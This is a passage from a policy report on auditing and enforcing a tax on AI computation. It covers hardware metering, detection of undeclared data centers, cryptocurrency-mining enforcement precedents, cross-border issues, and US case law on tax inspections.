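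*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing taps on every link between a data center and the outside world. The taps would cover the requests customers send to a language model and the answers they receive, which is the traffic that must be counted for a token tax. They would not directly detect work whose results stay in the building, such as training a new model, so a tax on FLOP would require taps on the internal network too.

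Power sensors are better at identifying the kind of work than the amount. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and took 930 five-second recordings as the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software used only the current to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. When they disguised training as inference, the software still detected at least 99% of it for three of the four disguises. It detected between 48% and 88% for the fourth until they added a rule aimed at that disguise, which raised the rate to at least 98%.

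This could help enforce the exemption for AI development that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. But under that exemption, an owner would want taxable inference to look like training, which is the opposite of what Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to monitor an H200 continuously. The software first learned the pattern of current during declared work, then raised an alarm when the current departed from it. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

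One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but at that rate the example site's 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day. An authority would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for chips that set them off repeatedly. The method also depends on reference recordings being made honestly. If they are incomplete or corrupted, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

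### Tests run over the network

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines how to tell whether a chip is busy without trusting the chip or the computer it sits in. A remote checker sends the chip a puzzle that takes a known time to solve. If the chip is already running an AI model, the puzzle and the model compete for its resources, and the answer comes back late.

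They built four such tests. The first is a search for a number that meets a random condition, which uses many parts of the chip at once. The second is a long calculation that the chip must do step by step. The third has the chip multiply large tables of numbers, using the same circuits as most AI work. The fourth checks the chip's memory. The checker places a large block of random data there and later asks for a calculation that needs all of it. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection.

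On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's ordinary memory than when it was in the chip's own memory, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too big to share the chip's memory with the test data, and the delay was visible. On the T4, an older and smaller chip, larger models slowed the search puzzle more than smaller ones did.

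The tests also interfere with commercial work. In ten-minute trials, the search, step-by-step and multiplication puzzles increased power use and took up memory. The search and step-by-step puzzles also noticeably slowed the language model's output. The memory test, which ran at random moments, had almost no effect on power or speed. But its 60 gigabytes of data take up three-quarters of a typical H100's memory, and few owners would accept losing that much.

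Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for deciding that a chip is busy and did not calculate how often the tests would be wrong. If errors were rare, an authority could test chips at random moments to estimate how often they are busy. If chips were busy 40% of the time, about 9,200 tests would measure that rate to within one percentage point. At the example site, this would require less than one test per chip per year.

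Even then, the authority would know how often the chips were busy but not how many operations they performed, because a busy chip can run well below its maximum speed.

### Counters on the chip

The most direct way to measure a chip's work is to have the chip count it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a meter on the chip could record clock cycles or another sign of activity, ideally in a protected area that the owner's software can't alter. The chip would then sign the reading with its private key, as it does in the timed location checks. The authority would have to trust the chip's designer but, in principle, not the owner.

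According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and the owner's software can access them, so they are suitable for monitoring cooperative owners but are weak evidence against dishonest ones. On-chip readings can be very informative if no one has falsified them. Kimpson cites an experiment by Rahman and Tajdari that used readings from nine types of GPU to identify training with 98% accuracy.

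Ansari classifies tamper-resistant metering as still needing research and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it. Chips with the new meters would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, most of the world's AI chips would have the meters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Even a perfect counter would leave some legal questions open. Programs sometimes repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to tax the repetition and whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. If 200 of a site's 10,000 chips send no readings, the authority has to determine whether they are broken or running untaxed.

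### Full access to the model and its logs

With full access, an auditor can take a request from the company's logs, run it again and see whether the result matches. This used to be unreliable because computers round numbers, so doing the same calculation in a different order can give a slightly different answer.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an auditor can exactly reproduce a model's output on Nvidia hardware, without slowing the service, if the software avoids one class of operations whose order isn't fixed. The company running the model has to record the type of chip, the exact model weights (the numbers the model learned in training), how it divided the work among chips, and the software versions. For most software, it also has to record how many requests the chips were processing together.

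The auditor can re-run a random sample rather than everything, just as an inspector would check a sample of registered chips. The auditor could also count the tokens and calculate the operations for each request, so this method would work for either tax.

Re-running requests shows whether the recorded entries are true, but not whether the log is complete. An owner could leave out a tenth of its customers and still pass every one of these checks. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the log with other evidence, such as customers' bills, the network traffic leaving the building or the number of chip-hours not accounted for.

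The company would also have to let an outsider use its model weights, often its most valuable secret. That would be hard to justify for a routine tax audit, even where the law allowed it.

### The proposed audit of a token tax

Irwin and colleagues combine some of these methods in their three-stage audit for a token tax. The cloud provider that hosts the AI company would carry out the audit and report the tax due.

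In the first stage, a "black-box" audit, the provider compares the reported tokens with its own logs. The fallback is a standard figure for that type of model, based on average use. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from the "norm taxes" that oil-producing countries such as Norway have used against underreporting. As a last resort, a "white-box" audit requires the AI company to share how its model produced the tokens.

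Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two stages are "unsolved problems", so for now a token tax would require white-box audits. The black-box stage is difficult because many models produce reasoning tokens that customers never see, and because a company might run a cheaper model than the one it reports. Standard figures don't fully solve the problem, because the auditor still has to know which model was running and someone has to keep the averages up to date. They still rate the token tax's "auditability" as high in their comparison of tax designs.

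An average is also a poor choice for a fallback. Suppose a company answers a billion requests a month with 1,500 tokens each, and the average for its type of model is 1,000. If the black-box audit fails, the company's taxable total drops from 1.5 trillion tokens to 1 trillion. Companies that use more tokens per request than average would then have a reason to make the audit fail. Setting the fallback well above the average would remove this incentive for most companies and give them a reason to keep good records.

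The plan also relies on the cloud provider being separate from the company it checks, which isn't the case when Google runs its own models. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a combined company, but it would then be auditing itself.

### Tokens or FLOP

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP because they think tokens track economic value better. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer later improves the software so that the same 1,000 tokens take half as many operations. The website replaces as much human work as before, but a FLOP tax on it would fall by half, while a token tax would stay the same. They also want different rates for different models. Rates could vary by language too, since the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.

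The example depends on the number of tokens staying fixed. If the next version of the model writes an equally good website in 500 tokens, the token tax falls by half. If it first generates 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the tax could rise sixfold for the same website. Neither unit measures value directly, which is a good argument for taxing the price customers pay.

Irwin and colleagues concede, in reply to the case for a FLOP tax, that FLOP "may be easier to audit". An authority can calculate an upper limit on FLOP from the number and type of chips, as in the example of the 10,000 H100s, and narrow it with electricity readings. It can't do the same for tokens without knowing which model was running. A FLOP tax would also cover training, which a tax on tokens sold would miss. A developer could train a model for six months on the example site's chips and owe no token tax until it had customers.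 This makes FLOP the better base for a tax meant to slow AI development.

Irwin and colleagues are open to combining token counts with FLOP estimates. An authority could, for instance, tax tokens and use FLOP estimates to identify companies whose token counts look too low for their hardware.

### Self-hosting

When a law firm uses a chatbot through the cloud, the cloud provider records the chip-hours, the AI company records the tokens, and the law firm has an invoice. If the firm instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server, there is no sale or invoice, and the only record of the tokens is on a computer the firm controls. The firm could delete that record or never keep one, and no other company's accounts would reveal this.

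To close this gap, Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international registry of advanced GPUs and on hardware that can attest to how it is used. The registry would show who has chips but not how much they use them, and attestation would need tamper-resistant counters, which don't yet exist.

Until they do, an authority could presume a level of utilization and let owners prove a lower one. Suppose the law firm has 80 registered H100s, the tax is again 3 cents per 10^18 FLOP and the presumed utilization is 60%. The firm would owe about $45,400 a year. If it could prove utilization of only 20%, it would owe $15,100, so a meter the authority trusts would be worth up to $30,000 a year to the firm. The owner of a single H100 would save only $378 a year and would probably accept the presumption. For small owners, the tax on use would then amount to a tax on ownership, and it would apply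 only to chips the authority knows about.

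## Finding undeclared hardware at home and abroad

Tax returns, registries and meters only help with hardware that has been declared to the authority. To find the rest, the authority can look for outward signs of heavy computing, such as cooling equipment and steady electricity use, or pay people for information. Looking for outward signs works well for large sites but badly for small ones, and it doesn't help with chips in another country.

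### What a data center looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so 10,000 H100s need a cooling system that can remove about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider cooling equipment the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings. A 10-megawatt system usually has a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual from the air.

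A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container, cooled by a type of air conditioner found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Smaller data centers are also harder to identify from their electricity use. A data center draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and paper mills draw steady power too, and far more of these customers use 100 kilowatts than 10 megawatts.

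Large sites leave other evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that their power lines are easy to see in satellite images. Epoch AI finds sites partly from land use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covered 75 sites. A small site needs fewer permits and employs fewer people who might mention it.

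Koopmanschap and Barten assess detection at four sizes, with and without an owner who tries to hide the site.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If the owner doesn't hide the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Detectable | Hard to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | A hidden site can't be ruled out |
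| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Satellites fail; aircraft and power records help somewhat | Satellites, aircraft and power records all fail |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Satellites, aircraft and power records all fail | The same |

The paper acknowledges that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, and that its estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain. It also leaves out consumer GPUs and legal obstacles. A tax authority can buy commercial satellite images but can't count on help from intelligence agencies.

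The only analysis is a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to show that the software can't detect small data centers, since software that finds half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

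### Hiding a site on purpose

An owner could hide chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts, and that this would be less than a fifth of total electricity use at fewer than 1,000 American sites. That count excludes data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which the authority would already know about.

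With so few possible hosts, inspectors could visit many of them. If 10 out of 1,000 hid chips, about 260 random visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If only one did, the same chance would take 950 visits. The chips' owner would also need a refinery or steel mill to cooperate, and at Loudoun County's rate, hiding the chips would avoid only about $1.2 million in first-year tax, which the owner would have to share with the host.

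More elaborate hiding places make even less sense for avoiding a tax. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Sites in mines would be easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be easiest, because its deliveries and staff would not attract attention.

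Owners who generate their own power stay out of the utility's records, but they need fuel and, for large generators, usually permits. For a suspected underground site, investigators could place sensors nearby to pick up vibrations from fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that investigators can use such sensors to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country, and that an owner can dampen the vibrations.

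### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose 100 hidden sites, each with about 100 chips, are among a million businesses with similar electricity use. The authority has a test that catches 95% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other businesses. The test would flag 95 hidden sites and 9,999 innocent businesses, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged businesses would have hidden chips.

The test performs badly because hidden sites are rare. For half of the flagged businesses to have a hidden site, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 of the businesses that don't, and few patterns in an electricity bill are distinctive enough for that.

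A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, the two together would flag about 90 hidden sites and 100 innocent businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records for this reason, and treat the two as independent. That seems optimistic for small sites, because a cold store has large cooling machines and uses electricity steadily, so it could fail both tests.

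The authority could also exclude businesses whose trade explains their power use. If that removed nine-tenths of the million without removing any hidden sites, the first test would flag about 1,000 innocent businesses, and nearly 9% of all flagged businesses would be hidden sites. But evaders would then have a reason to hide chips in the excluded businesses, such as supermarkets.

Checking all 10,094 flagged businesses at $1,000 each would cost $10.1 million. At Loudoun's rate, the 95 sites would owe $5.9 million in their first year and $17.7 million over five years, so the tax would cover the cost of the search only if the owners kept the chips and went on paying. Writing to each business to ask what uses the power would be much cheaper than visiting, and most could answer in a sentence. Visiting those that don't answer would raise the same legal questions as any search based on suspicion.

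There are far fewer large sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. That was probably an undercount even in 2023, but an authority could still check every large site in its own country by hand.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Governments have been looking for hidden Bitcoin-mining computers for years. Miners run specialized machines that make trillions of guesses a second, and a miner whose guess is right earns new coins. China, once the world's largest mining country, banned mining in 2021.

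*Bitcoin mining* (2022), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, estimated China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021, 22.29% in September and 21.11% in January 2022. The estimates used data from mining pools, whose members combine their machines and share the rewards. Pools can see the internet addresses members connect from, but a member can hide its location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another country. The same data put Germany's share at 3.06% and Ireland's at 1.97%, although the Centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

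The Centre doubted that miners had rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. It thought it more likely that many had kept mining, hiding their locations when the ban began and later growing confident enough to connect through Chinese addresses again. If so, the estimate fell to zero while many machines were still running.

Later estimates use more kinds of evidence. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a method that combines pool data with sales of mining machines and information about the software they run. Philpot (2026) used this method in the third-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* and put China's share of global hashrate at 12.2%, third after the United States and Russia. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025) reports a higher estimate of 15% to 20% from the analytics firm CryptoQuant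 in late 2025.

Sales records support the view that mining in China recovered. Blockhead reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A seller's accounts can reveal hardware that internet addresses miss, but the accounts don't show where the machines went. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) notes that public data doesn't break down China's mining by region, but several people in the supply chain pointed to Xinjiang.

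China's 12.2% share of global Bitcoin mining probably draws between 2 and 3 gigawatts, assuming the machines use 17 to 25 joules per trillion guesses. The same electricity could run two or three million H100s. Some local officials may have chosen to leave the machines alone, so the continued mining doesn't prove that the authorities couldn't find them. When the authorities acted in Xinjiang in December 2025, about 13% of China's mining capacity went offline, according to Philpot's second-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

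### Small sites in Malaysia

Malaysia has looked harder for small sites. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that the national electricity company found 13,827 premises that stole power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. Police use drones to find unexpected heat and handheld sensors to detect irregular power use, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). Miners respond by installing heat shields and moving between empty shops and abandoned houses. Some also play recordings of birdsong to cover the noise of the machines, and neighbors have complained to the police about the bird sounds.

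The losses average about $80,000 per site, which would buy a year of electricity for a 90-kilowatt site, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. So Malaysia has found thousands of sites roughly as small as one with 100 H100s, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect physical methods to fail.

But stealing electricity makes a site easier to find. A utility can detect theft by comparing the power it sends to a street with the total on its customers' meters, but this comparison would not reveal a tax evader who pays the electricity bill. It is also unclear what share of Malaysia's illegal miners the police have caught. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri of the University of Malaya told DW, in *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), that the loss figure covers only premises that inspectors found.

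### Kazakhstan's tax on mining electricity

Kazakhstan has the closest precedent for a tax on computing. From January 2022 it charged cryptocurrency miners 1 tenge (about a quarter of a US cent at the time) per kilowatt-hour of electricity, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* (2021). Many miners had moved there from China, and not all had registered.

Kazakhstan's energy minister said registered miners used more than 600 megawatts and unregistered ones 340 megawatts, as The Block reported in *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. CoinGeek's *Block reward miners are eating up Kazakhstan electricity* cites estimates that unregistered miners used twice as much as registered ones, or about 1,200 megawatts. On those figures, between a third and two-thirds of the taxable electricity was undeclared. At 1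 tenge per kilowatt-hour, the tax on that electricity would be 3 billion to 10.5 billion tenge a year.

The minister's estimate was probably too low. In three days in February 2022, mobile teams shut down 34 illegal mining sites totaling 202 megawatts in only four regions, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The government added that illegal mining took place in every region. The sites averaged 6 megawatts, large enough for a grid operator to notice.

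The tax later became more complicated. ForkLog's *Kazakhstan's president signs law setting mining tax rates* describes a scale from 10 tenge per kilowatt-hour for miners who paid the lowest electricity prices to 1 tenge for those who paid the highest. Auditors then had to check the price miners paid for power as well as the amount they used. By 2026 the general rate was 2 tenge, with a lower rate of 1 tenge for renewable power or power that miners generated themselves, according to Unicase's *Taxation of Mining and Cryptocurrency Circulation in Kazakhstan. Part II* (2026).

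Miners with no working meter can now owe 25 tenge per kilowatt-hour. A 10-megawatt site running all year would owe 175 million tenge at the general rate and 2.2 billion at the penalty rate, which gives its owner a strong reason to keep the meter working. Mining pools must also tell the tax authority each month how they divided coins among their members. Both rules improve reporting by miners the authority already knows about, but the penalty rate doesn't help it find others.

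Kazakhstan has had more success at the border. Valiyeva (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* that licensed miners paid about 35 billion tenge in taxes between 2023 and May 2026. Most of this was value-added tax on imported machines, and the rest came from the electricity charge and other taxes.

Russia's experience has been similar. In June 2025 its Finance Ministry said only 30% of miners had joined the tax service's register, according to crypto.news' *Only 30% of Russian crypto miners registered, says Finance Ministry*. The next month the government introduced a separate registry of mining machines, which The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* (2025) describes as a way to track power use and support taxes. Miners were expected to pay about 567 million rubles in tax for 2025, less than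 a tenth of the 6 billion officials had hoped for, according to *Russian mining tax revenue falls below expectations* (2026). An unrealistic forecast may explain some of that gap.

### How AI hardware differs from mining machines

A Bitcoin mining machine is easier to hide than a server full of AI chips. It needs only electricity and a slow internet connection, and its owner needs no customers because the Bitcoin network pays automatically. A company that sells AI services has to advertise, send invoices and answer complaints. Training a large model also requires fast links between chips, so it is hard to spread the work across many small sites.

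Miners can also switch off their machines when an inspector arrives or power is expensive, and lose only the coins they would have earned. An executive quoted by Philpot says the AI data centers replacing miners can't yet power down like that.

AI chips cost far more per kilowatt than cryptocurrency mining machines. A new mining machine typically costs a few thousand dollars and draws more than 3 kilowatts, while a $30,000 H100 draws about 1 kilowatt including its share of the server. The owner of a hidden AI site therefore has much more to lose than the owner of a mining site that draws the same power if the government can seize the equipment, but can also afford better concealment.

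The total amount of hidden hardware would be harder to estimate for AI than for Bitcoin mining. Anyone can calculate how much mining is happening worldwide from how quickly the Bitcoin network finds new blocks, so analysts only have to divide a known total among countries. There is no public total for AI work. The nearest substitute is factory records of how many chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use these to estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

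Chinese miners were evading a ban, and Malaysian miners were stealing electricity, their main input, so both had more to gain from hiding than someone avoiding a 2% or 3% tax. Kazakhstan's miners are a better comparison because their tax was only a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and many still did not register. But registering would also have exposed them to other taxes and to limits on their power supply.

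### Informants and rewards

People who work at a hidden site know what is there. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many claims about AI, including those about chip production. They would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centers.

The chance of a tip rises quickly with the number of people who know about an undeclared site. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With two people, the chance of at least one report is about 10%. With 17, it is 58%, just above the level at which a 75% fraud penalty makes evasion unprofitable. With 30, it is 79%. The real figures would differ because colleagues influence one another. A site with 20 chips may need only its owner, but one with 10,000 chips needs electricians, guards and technicians.

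Rewards make a tip more likely. US law entitles an informant to between 15% and 30% of what the IRS collects because of the information, if the amount in dispute is more than $2 million. In 2012 the IRS paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker who revealed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans hide money.

The $2 million threshold would exclude most small sites. If a federal tax matched Loudoun's rate, an owner who hid 1,000 new chips for five years would owe about $1.9 million in tax and $1.4 million in fraud penalties, and an informant could receive between $490,000 and $980,000. For 100 chips, the tax and penalties would total about $330,000, which is below the threshold, so the IRS would decide whether to pay a reward. Congress could set a lower threshold for a hardware tax, but the authority would then receive more tips from rivals and angry neighbors, many of them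 wrong.

Some tips are free, such as videos that people post online. The Star describes a half-empty Malaysian shopping mall that took in Bitcoin miners in 2022. The machines were gone by early 2025, after a video of them spread on TikTok.

### Chips rented abroad

An American company can also avoid a tax on domestic hardware, legally under most designs, by renting chips in Canada or Iceland.

Whether a tax would drive data centers abroad depends on its rate. Renting an H100 at $2 an hour for five years costs $87,600, and Loudoun's tax on the chip over that time is about $1,870, or 2% of the rent. Paying 4.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour for electricity would add about as much to the cost of running the chip. Loudoun has kept its very large data center industry at this rate, so a similar national tax would probably not drive many data centers abroad, but a tax of 20% of the rent might.

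Training is easier to move abroad, because a developer can train a model on foreign chips and bring home only the finished weights, which fit on a few ordinary drives. Chinese companies reportedly train models in Malaysian data centers to get around US export controls (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). A US tax on operations would miss training abroad unless the law charged American developers for it wherever it took place.

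American companies already file balance sheets with the IRS for the foreign companies they control, and Congress could require them to list those companies' AI chips as well. To find chips abroad that have foreign owners, the IRS would depend on other governments or on American customers.

### What tax authorities tell one another

More than 100 governments automatically exchange information about bank accounts. For example, a bank in Luxembourg reports a French customer's balance and interest to its own government, which passes them to France each year. The United States has a separate system for Americans' foreign accounts. From 2027, dozens of countries will also exchange records of cryptocurrency transactions.

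Governments also exchange reports on large multinational groups, generally those with revenue of at least €750 million. These reports give each group's revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets by country. If a technology company reported $300 million of equipment and 20 employees in Iceland, a tax authority could reasonably guess that it had a data center there. But the report wouldn't list the chips, and international rules don't allow an authority to calculate a tax bill from these reports alone.

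No government automatically sends another a list of servers, chip-hours or cloud customers. A tax authority can ask a treaty partner about a particular taxpayer if the treaty covers the tax and the authority explains why the information is relevant. It can't ask Iceland, for example, for the names of everyone who rented an H100 there. To exchange such information automatically, governments would have to agree on a common form and require their cloud companies to fill it in. The system for exchanging bank account information took years to negotiate, even though governments had far more tax at stake.

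### Taxing at the place of use

A tax on sales to customers at home doesn't depend on where the chips are. Irwin and colleagues' token tax works this way, as do value-added taxes on digital services. A foreign company that sells AI services to American households would register with the IRS and pay tax on those sales. Business customers could pay the tax themselves, since they have invoices and generally want to deduct the cost from their taxable income.

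Sellers would have to find out where each customer is. Customers can hide their internet addresses, as Bitcoin miners do, but a bank card's billing address is harder to fake. A small foreign company with no American staff or assets could still ignore the tax. The IRS would then have to ask card companies to withhold the money, or accept the loss.

Self-hosting is a gap here too. For instance, a bank could own chips in Ireland and use them for its own staff in New York. Applying the Wyden staff's minimum on receipts abroad would then require the bank's Irish accounts.

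In their white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff leave foreign data centers that serve American customers for "further consideration." They suggest that barriers other than tax might keep companies from moving abroad. US export controls on advanced chips could be one such barrier, though a later administration could relax them.

### President Trump's threat

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said he would stop American companies from building data centers abroad or impose a "tremendous tax" on those that did. He acknowledged that he hadn't discussed the idea with his officials, according to *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026). Bragg notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and that it is unclear how Trump would carry out the idea.

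Most data centers would be easy to find. Deutscher reports that Amazon's cloud division has announced an €18 billion investment in Germany for next year, partly for data centers, and that Google has committed €13 billion to computing infrastructure and related assets in Finland. Companies rarely keep projects of this size secret, since they need permits and often want credit for the jobs they create.

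Defining what the tax covers would be much harder. Deutscher points out that the big cloud companies' foreign data centers contain many graphics processors but also do general work, and that some are older than today's language models. A tax on building abroad would also miss an American company that signed a long lease with a foreign landlord. If the tax covered leases, it would apply to companies that had little choice but to use data centers abroad, because some countries require firms to process certain data within their borders.

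### Data centers in orbit

Wyden's staff would tax any services that data centers in space provide to American customers. If an operator claimed that its satellites were foreign assets, its American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments, so the IRS could collect without reaching the operator. As the white paper stands, however, customers would owe nothing extra for using chips in Canada.

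Orbital hardware would be hard to hide. Governments and amateurs track satellites, and launching states are supposed to register them with the United Nations. In orbit, the 10-megawatt example site would need about 25,000 square meters of solar panels, assuming the panels convert 30% of sunlight to electricity. An authority could estimate the power supply from the panels' size, but it couldn't send inspectors to count the chips.

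The withholding tax would raise little for now. Breaking Defense's *Despite peak hype, orbital data centers for AI not yet ready* (2026) found growing enthusiasm for orbital data centers in industry but not yet at the Pentagon, where one expert described the attitude as "If they build it, we might come." *Evaluating Space Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) predicts that the first orbital data centers will do AI training and other work that can tolerate delays. The tax would not apply to a company that trains its own model on its own satellites, because no customer pays for the work.

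## Inspecting offices, data centers and homes

An inspector can establish facts that paperwork can't, such as whether a chip that its owner reported as scrapped is still running. But the owner may refuse entry, and the authority's options then depend heavily on whether the site is a warehouse, an office or a home.

### What an inspection involves

At the 10,000-chip example site, an inspector would bring a random list of serial numbers from the registry, and staff would lead the inspector to the racks. The chips sit under heat sinks inside the servers, so reading a chip's serial number could mean switching off a server that earns $16 an hour. It is quicker to have each server list its chips and each chip sign a message. If 5% of the registered chips were missing, 59 checks would probably reveal it, and at five minutes each they would take about five hours. Spot checks for unregistered chips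 would add to that time.

In a shared data center, tenants keep their servers in locked cages. The landlord may have a key but no right to let an inspector in. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk couldn't consent to a police search of a guest's room, and a tenant could make the same argument about a cage. An inspector might therefore need permission from dozens of companies to check one building.

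A law firm with 80 chips may keep them all in one server room, but the inspector has to walk past desks covered in clients' files to reach it. In a house, an inspector can count the GPUs in a gaming computer in a minute once the side panel is off, but has to look in every room to make sure there isn't a second computer.

### The tax code's power of entry

Federal tax officials already have a power of entry that might cover AI chips. Under the U.S. Code's *Entry of premises for examination of taxable objects*, they may enter "any building or place" where someone makes or keeps "articles or objects subject to tax", to the extent needed to examine those items. They may enter at night only if the premises are open then.

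Whether this power of entry applies would depend on the tax base. A federal tax on chips would make every chip a taxable object. A tax on electricity, tokens or receipts probably wouldn't, because it would not tax the servers themselves, so Congress would have to write a new power of entry. The wording of the existing power does not exclude homes.

An owner who turns the officials away owes $500 for each refusal, under the U.S. Code's *Penalty for refusal to permit entry or examination*. Loudoun County's tax on a new $30,000 chip is about $620 in the first year. At that rate, an owner hiding even one chip would save money by refusing entry and paying the fine, if the refusal had no other consequences.

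The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), considered whether officials can do more than collect the $500. A federal agent who was a guest at a party in a New York catering business noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax. Agents came back during another party, looked around the cellar without permission and asked to see the locked storeroom. The company's president refused and asked if they had a warrant. The agents said they didn't need one, broke the lock and took bottles they apparently suspected someone had refilled.

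The Court ruled against the agents. It accepted that Congress has broad power over inspections of the liquor trade, but found that Congress had chosen to fine people who refuse and had not authorized agents to break in without a warrant. Chief Justice Warren Burger, one of three dissenters, thought it naive to let a dealer with a large illegal stock choose between a $500 fine and certain discovery. At the time, $500 bought four or five cases of spirits. The fine is still $500, although prices have risen roughly eightfold since.

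### Warrants without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts generally treat a search of private property without consent or a warrant as unreasonable. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied this to routine inspections in two cases decided on the same day. A San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector into his apartment (*Camara v. Municipal Court*), and the owner of a locked warehouse had turned away a fire inspector (*See v. City of Seattle*). The Court held that the authorities could not punish either man for insisting on a warrant.

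The government later argued that tax collection deserved an exception. In *G. M. Leasing Corp. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1977, IRS agents were collecting a man's unpaid tax from a company that held his luxury cars. Without a warrant, they seized some of the cars from streets and parking lots, then forced their way into a cottage that the company used as an office and took its books. The Court allowed the seizure of the cars, because it did not intrude on anyone's privacy, but not the entry into the office. It said that intrusive searches by tax collectors were among the main evils the Fourth Amendment was meant to end.

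An inspector can sometimes get a warrant without evidence that the owner has done anything wrong. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho had refused to admit a federal safety inspector. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant, but that the agency could get one by showing that reasonable legislative or administrative standards, such as a neutral plan for choosing sites, justified inspecting that workplace.

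This suits a hardware tax well. Random selection makes the authority's checks reliable and also reassures a judge that no official is pursuing a grudge. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

### Closely regulated businesses

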